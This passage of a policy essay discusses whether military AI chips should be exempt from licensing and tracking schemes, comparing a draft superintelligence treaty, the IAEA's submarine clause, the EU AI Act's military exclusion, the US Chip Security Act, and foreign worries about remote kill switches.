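An authority could also tie an exemption to a building. The site would keep a sealed beacon near the chips, and each chip would accept its permanent license only after the beacon had answered a challenge. If the answer arrived within five microseconds, the beacon couldn't be more than 750 meters away. Unlike the usual location check, this one wouldn't need a distant server, so it would work behind an air gap. None of the proposals describes this scheme. The timed exchange would have to be very simple, because computing a signature takes too long. The site would also need a spare beacon in case one failed. An owner could move the beacon along with the chips, so the scheme would mainly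 stop thieves.

A chip's exemption should end when the military disposes of it. The manufacturer could build in a second fuse that turns the license check back on, and the military would burn this fuse before selling or giving away a used chip. The draft treaty has a sensible rule that a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Without such a rule, a site could report 500 working chips as scrap and sell them.

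### The case for an exemption and the case against

Military owners can reasonably argue that licensing could shut down their chips during a war. That is when an army relies most on a cluster that breaks codes or plans air defenses, and when couriers, telephone lines and the licensing authority are most likely to fail or come under attack. An enemy could bomb the place where the authority signs licenses and wait for the chips to stop. Under a treaty, the enemy might be able to stop them without an attack by voting against renewal. A reserve of 126 days would be enough for a short war but not a long one.

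License requests also reveal information that a military would want to hide from the governments that might sit on an international authority. A defense ministry that couldn't get an exemption might pay for its own chips to be made outside the licensing system. The authority would then not even have sales records for those chips.

Treaty designers can reply that a limit on AI training matters most for organizations with the budget and motive to break it in secret, a description that fits armed forces better than most companies. With 10,000 exempt chips, a government could exceed the draft treaty's limit in a little over a day. Its rivals couldn't tell whether it was using the chips to plan supply routes or to train a forbidden model, so they would probably assume it was training the model and claim the same exemption.

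A government could also use a military exemption to cover a company's training run by signing a defense contract with the company and moving the work to an exempt site. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on a classified machine, so commercial and military AI overlap. An exemption limited to air-gapped sites would be somewhat harder to abuse, because outside customers couldn't rent the chips remotely.

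How much an exemption weakens chip licensing depends on what the licenses are for. If a country uses them to make smuggled chips worthless, letting the defense ministry sign its own licenses does very little harm, because the country's own army is not the main problem. If countries use them to enforce a treaty limit on one another's AI training, exempting the military defeats most of the treaty's purpose.

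### Military computing in the draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains no exemption for military computing. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would then have to update a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers at least every 90 days. Only clusters at or below the 16-H100 threshold would be automatically exempt. This would cover a ship or field unit with a single eight-chip H100 server, but almost every classified data center would exceed the threshold.

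The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. According to its commentary, militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and some of their large clusters may have nothing to do with AI. The commentary still requires verification that these clusters aren't doing anything dangerous. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A military that refused all access would therefore lose the use of its cluster.

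Defense ministries would probably object even more to how the information would be shared. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China, so each would get the other's register of military clusters. The commentary also acknowledges that different rules for different sites could make the treaty look unfair.

The treaty would require a country to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but only if every member of the Executive Council approves the visit. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own bases. In practice, the treaty would constrain other countries' armed forces more than those of the two countries with the most AI chips.

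Investigators could also find hidden clusters through sales records, since even classified programs probably bought their chips from ordinary suppliers. The draft suggests that international inspectors check samples of these records. This is a good reason to keep military purchases in the normal supply chain, even when the chips are exempt from licensing.

The draft treaty's commentary, but not its text, mentions operating licenses as an extra safeguard against countries leaving the treaty. New chips would need continuing approval from several countries, which could withhold it from a country that withdrew. The draft itself lists remote deactivation among its possible monitoring methods. Of the two, only licenses would work on an air-gapped military cluster, so its owner would fear that other countries could disable it by withholding approval.

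### The submarine clause in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have had a written rule for military exemptions since the early 1970s. It is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the agreements under which the IAEA inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) explains how the rule came about. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans these countries from making nuclear explosives but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as fueling a submarine. Committee 22, which negotiated the model agreement, therefore had to decide what would happen to inspections when a country used nuclear material this way.

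The text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) requires the country to tell the agency about the activity. The country must also make clear that it hasn't promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it won't use the material in weapons while inspections are suspended. The country and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances of the exemption. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Meanwhile, the country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its exempt material. The agency has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but its agreement doesn't involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

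A licensing law could require the defense ministry to report how many chips of each model were exempt and for how long, and to promise not to use them for forbidden training. The chips would need licenses again once they returned to civilian work. The licensing authority would learn nothing about what the exempt chips computed. It would learn the national totals, but these would reveal less than figures for each site.

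The clause fits a training limit less well, because a military that trains a very large model is doing what the limit forbids. Powering a submarine, by contrast, is a different activity from building a bomb, and the treaty permits it. Chips are also easier to remove than reactor fuel. Technicians can take a chip out of a server in minutes. The United States and Britain plan to give Australia sealed reactors that need no refueling, and getting uranium out of one would be difficult and conspicuous.

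More than fifty years after Committee 22 finished its work, no country seems to have completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Australia, which wants nuclear-powered submarines, was still discussing one with the IAEA in June 2026, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna. The embassy's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* welcomes Brazil's negotiation of similar "special procedures" for its own submarine program under a separate agreement. The meaning of the clause is also disputed, with a commentator in InDepthNews rejecting the IAEA Director General's view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves countries free to use inspected material for military purposes other than explosives.

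The negotiations also lend some support to the fear that one exemption leads to others. InDepthNews expects that countries such as South Korea and Japan may want nuclear submarines too if the Australian and Brazilian programs go ahead. In October 2025, President Trump announced that South Korea would build some in Philadelphia. South Korea has its own reasons for wanting them, so this doesn't prove that the Australian case prompted its decision. But each new program makes it harder for the agency to refuse similar terms to the next.

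INFCIRC/153 also has a separate exemption that lets a country ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material from inspection, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium counted at less than its full weight. Paragraph 14 has no such limit. A chip treaty could combine the two ideas by requiring countries to report military chips and setting a fixed limit on their number.

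Countries with nuclear weapons have much more freedom to exempt sites. Under the agreement published by the UK government (2018), Britain gives the IAEA a list of facilities with civilian nuclear material and can remove any of them at any time for national security reasons. It must give advance notice but doesn't need the agency's consent. If the leading AI powers negotiated a licensing treaty, they might well ask for similar terms. Rivals would at least see that a data center had been removed from the list and could ask why.

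### The EU's exclusion for military use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a purely legal exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its location. According to the Act's introductory text, the rules do apply to a military system that is later used for police or humanitarian work, and to a system with both military and civilian purposes.

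The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrower than it first appears, but nobody checks whether a use is exclusively military. Unlike a country using paragraph 14, an excluded user doesn't have to notify a regulator, report a quantity or agree on an end date. That may be tolerable for a product safety law, because an army's own software is unlikely to harm consumers. It would be a poor model for chip licensing, because a cluster can switch from a military job to a civilian one in minutes and an outside authority would have no record of the change.

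### What the Chip Security Act would do

The Chip Security Act, the closest thing to a chip control law now before Congress, needs no exemption for domestic military sites because it applies only to advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A classified cluster in California or New Mexico would be outside its scope. A cluster at an American base overseas might fall within it, unless the final text or the export regulations say otherwise.

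The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are. It would not create operating licenses, and a chip that failed a location check would keep running. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, meaning a technical or physical measure that helps verify whether somebody has diverted them. The department's options would include on-site audits, company statements and location signals from the chip.

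Having several verification options helps disconnected sites, because a law that required location signals would effectively have barred exports to air-gapped buyers. An allied defense ministry could accept audits instead, with managed access to protect its secrets. The Commerce Department would decide whether to offer that choice.

Rehman mainly objects that the bill calls the audits "periodic". The word doesn't require a fixed timetable, but the lack of a requirement for surprise visits would help an owner with missing chips. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the bill's wording supports the objection. The Commerce Department could address it by writing short-notice visits into its rules. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, given how fast AI is moving.

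In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, Newsroom America reported in November. Foster is the only source for this claim, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. On November 30 the company announced that "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. That makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, at least for connected data centers.

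The bill has had little open opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents it as a way to keep exported chips from the Chinese military, and wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records the committee vote as 42 to 0. Its supporters now want to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for adding the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

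As of December 4, the combined bill was not yet law, and its final text was still to come. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending.

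### Foreign buyers and remote disablement

Buyers abroad already worry that an American company or agency could switch off their chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would find ways to use them.

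The H20 had no operating license, and the Chip Security Act was then only a bill. If discussion of tracking alone caused this much trouble, chips that stopped working without a foreign signature would be very hard to sell in China. Beijing has continued to object since. In July 2026, when members of Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defense bill, Beijing called the American controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It also has an interest in promoting Chinese chips, so its complaints are not purely about security.

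Allies have similar concerns. In early 2025, politicians in several European countries asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon's program office said the aircraft has no kill switch. But the buyers do depend on the United States for spare parts and software updates, and an operating license would create the same kind of dependence with a much shorter deadline. An air force can fly for a while without new parts, but a cluster with one of Petrie's example licenses on each chip and no reserve would stop within a week.

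A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, posted by the US House Rules Committee, argues that security mechanisms could allow looser export rules and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. That incentive might persuade a commercial cloud company to accept controls, but a defense ministry would probably care more about who holds the licensing key.

Manufacturers could build chips that accept a license from either the seller's government or the buyer's. Neither government could then shut down the other's clusters, and a stolen chip would still be useless without a license from one of them. The manufacturer could limit the buyer's key to the device IDs of the chips it had purchased, so that the buyer couldn't license smuggled chips. If the chips instead needed signatures from both governments, either one could stop them. The United States might prefer that for a customer it didn't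 fully trust, but a customer that understood the difference would be unlikely to put such chips in a military data center.
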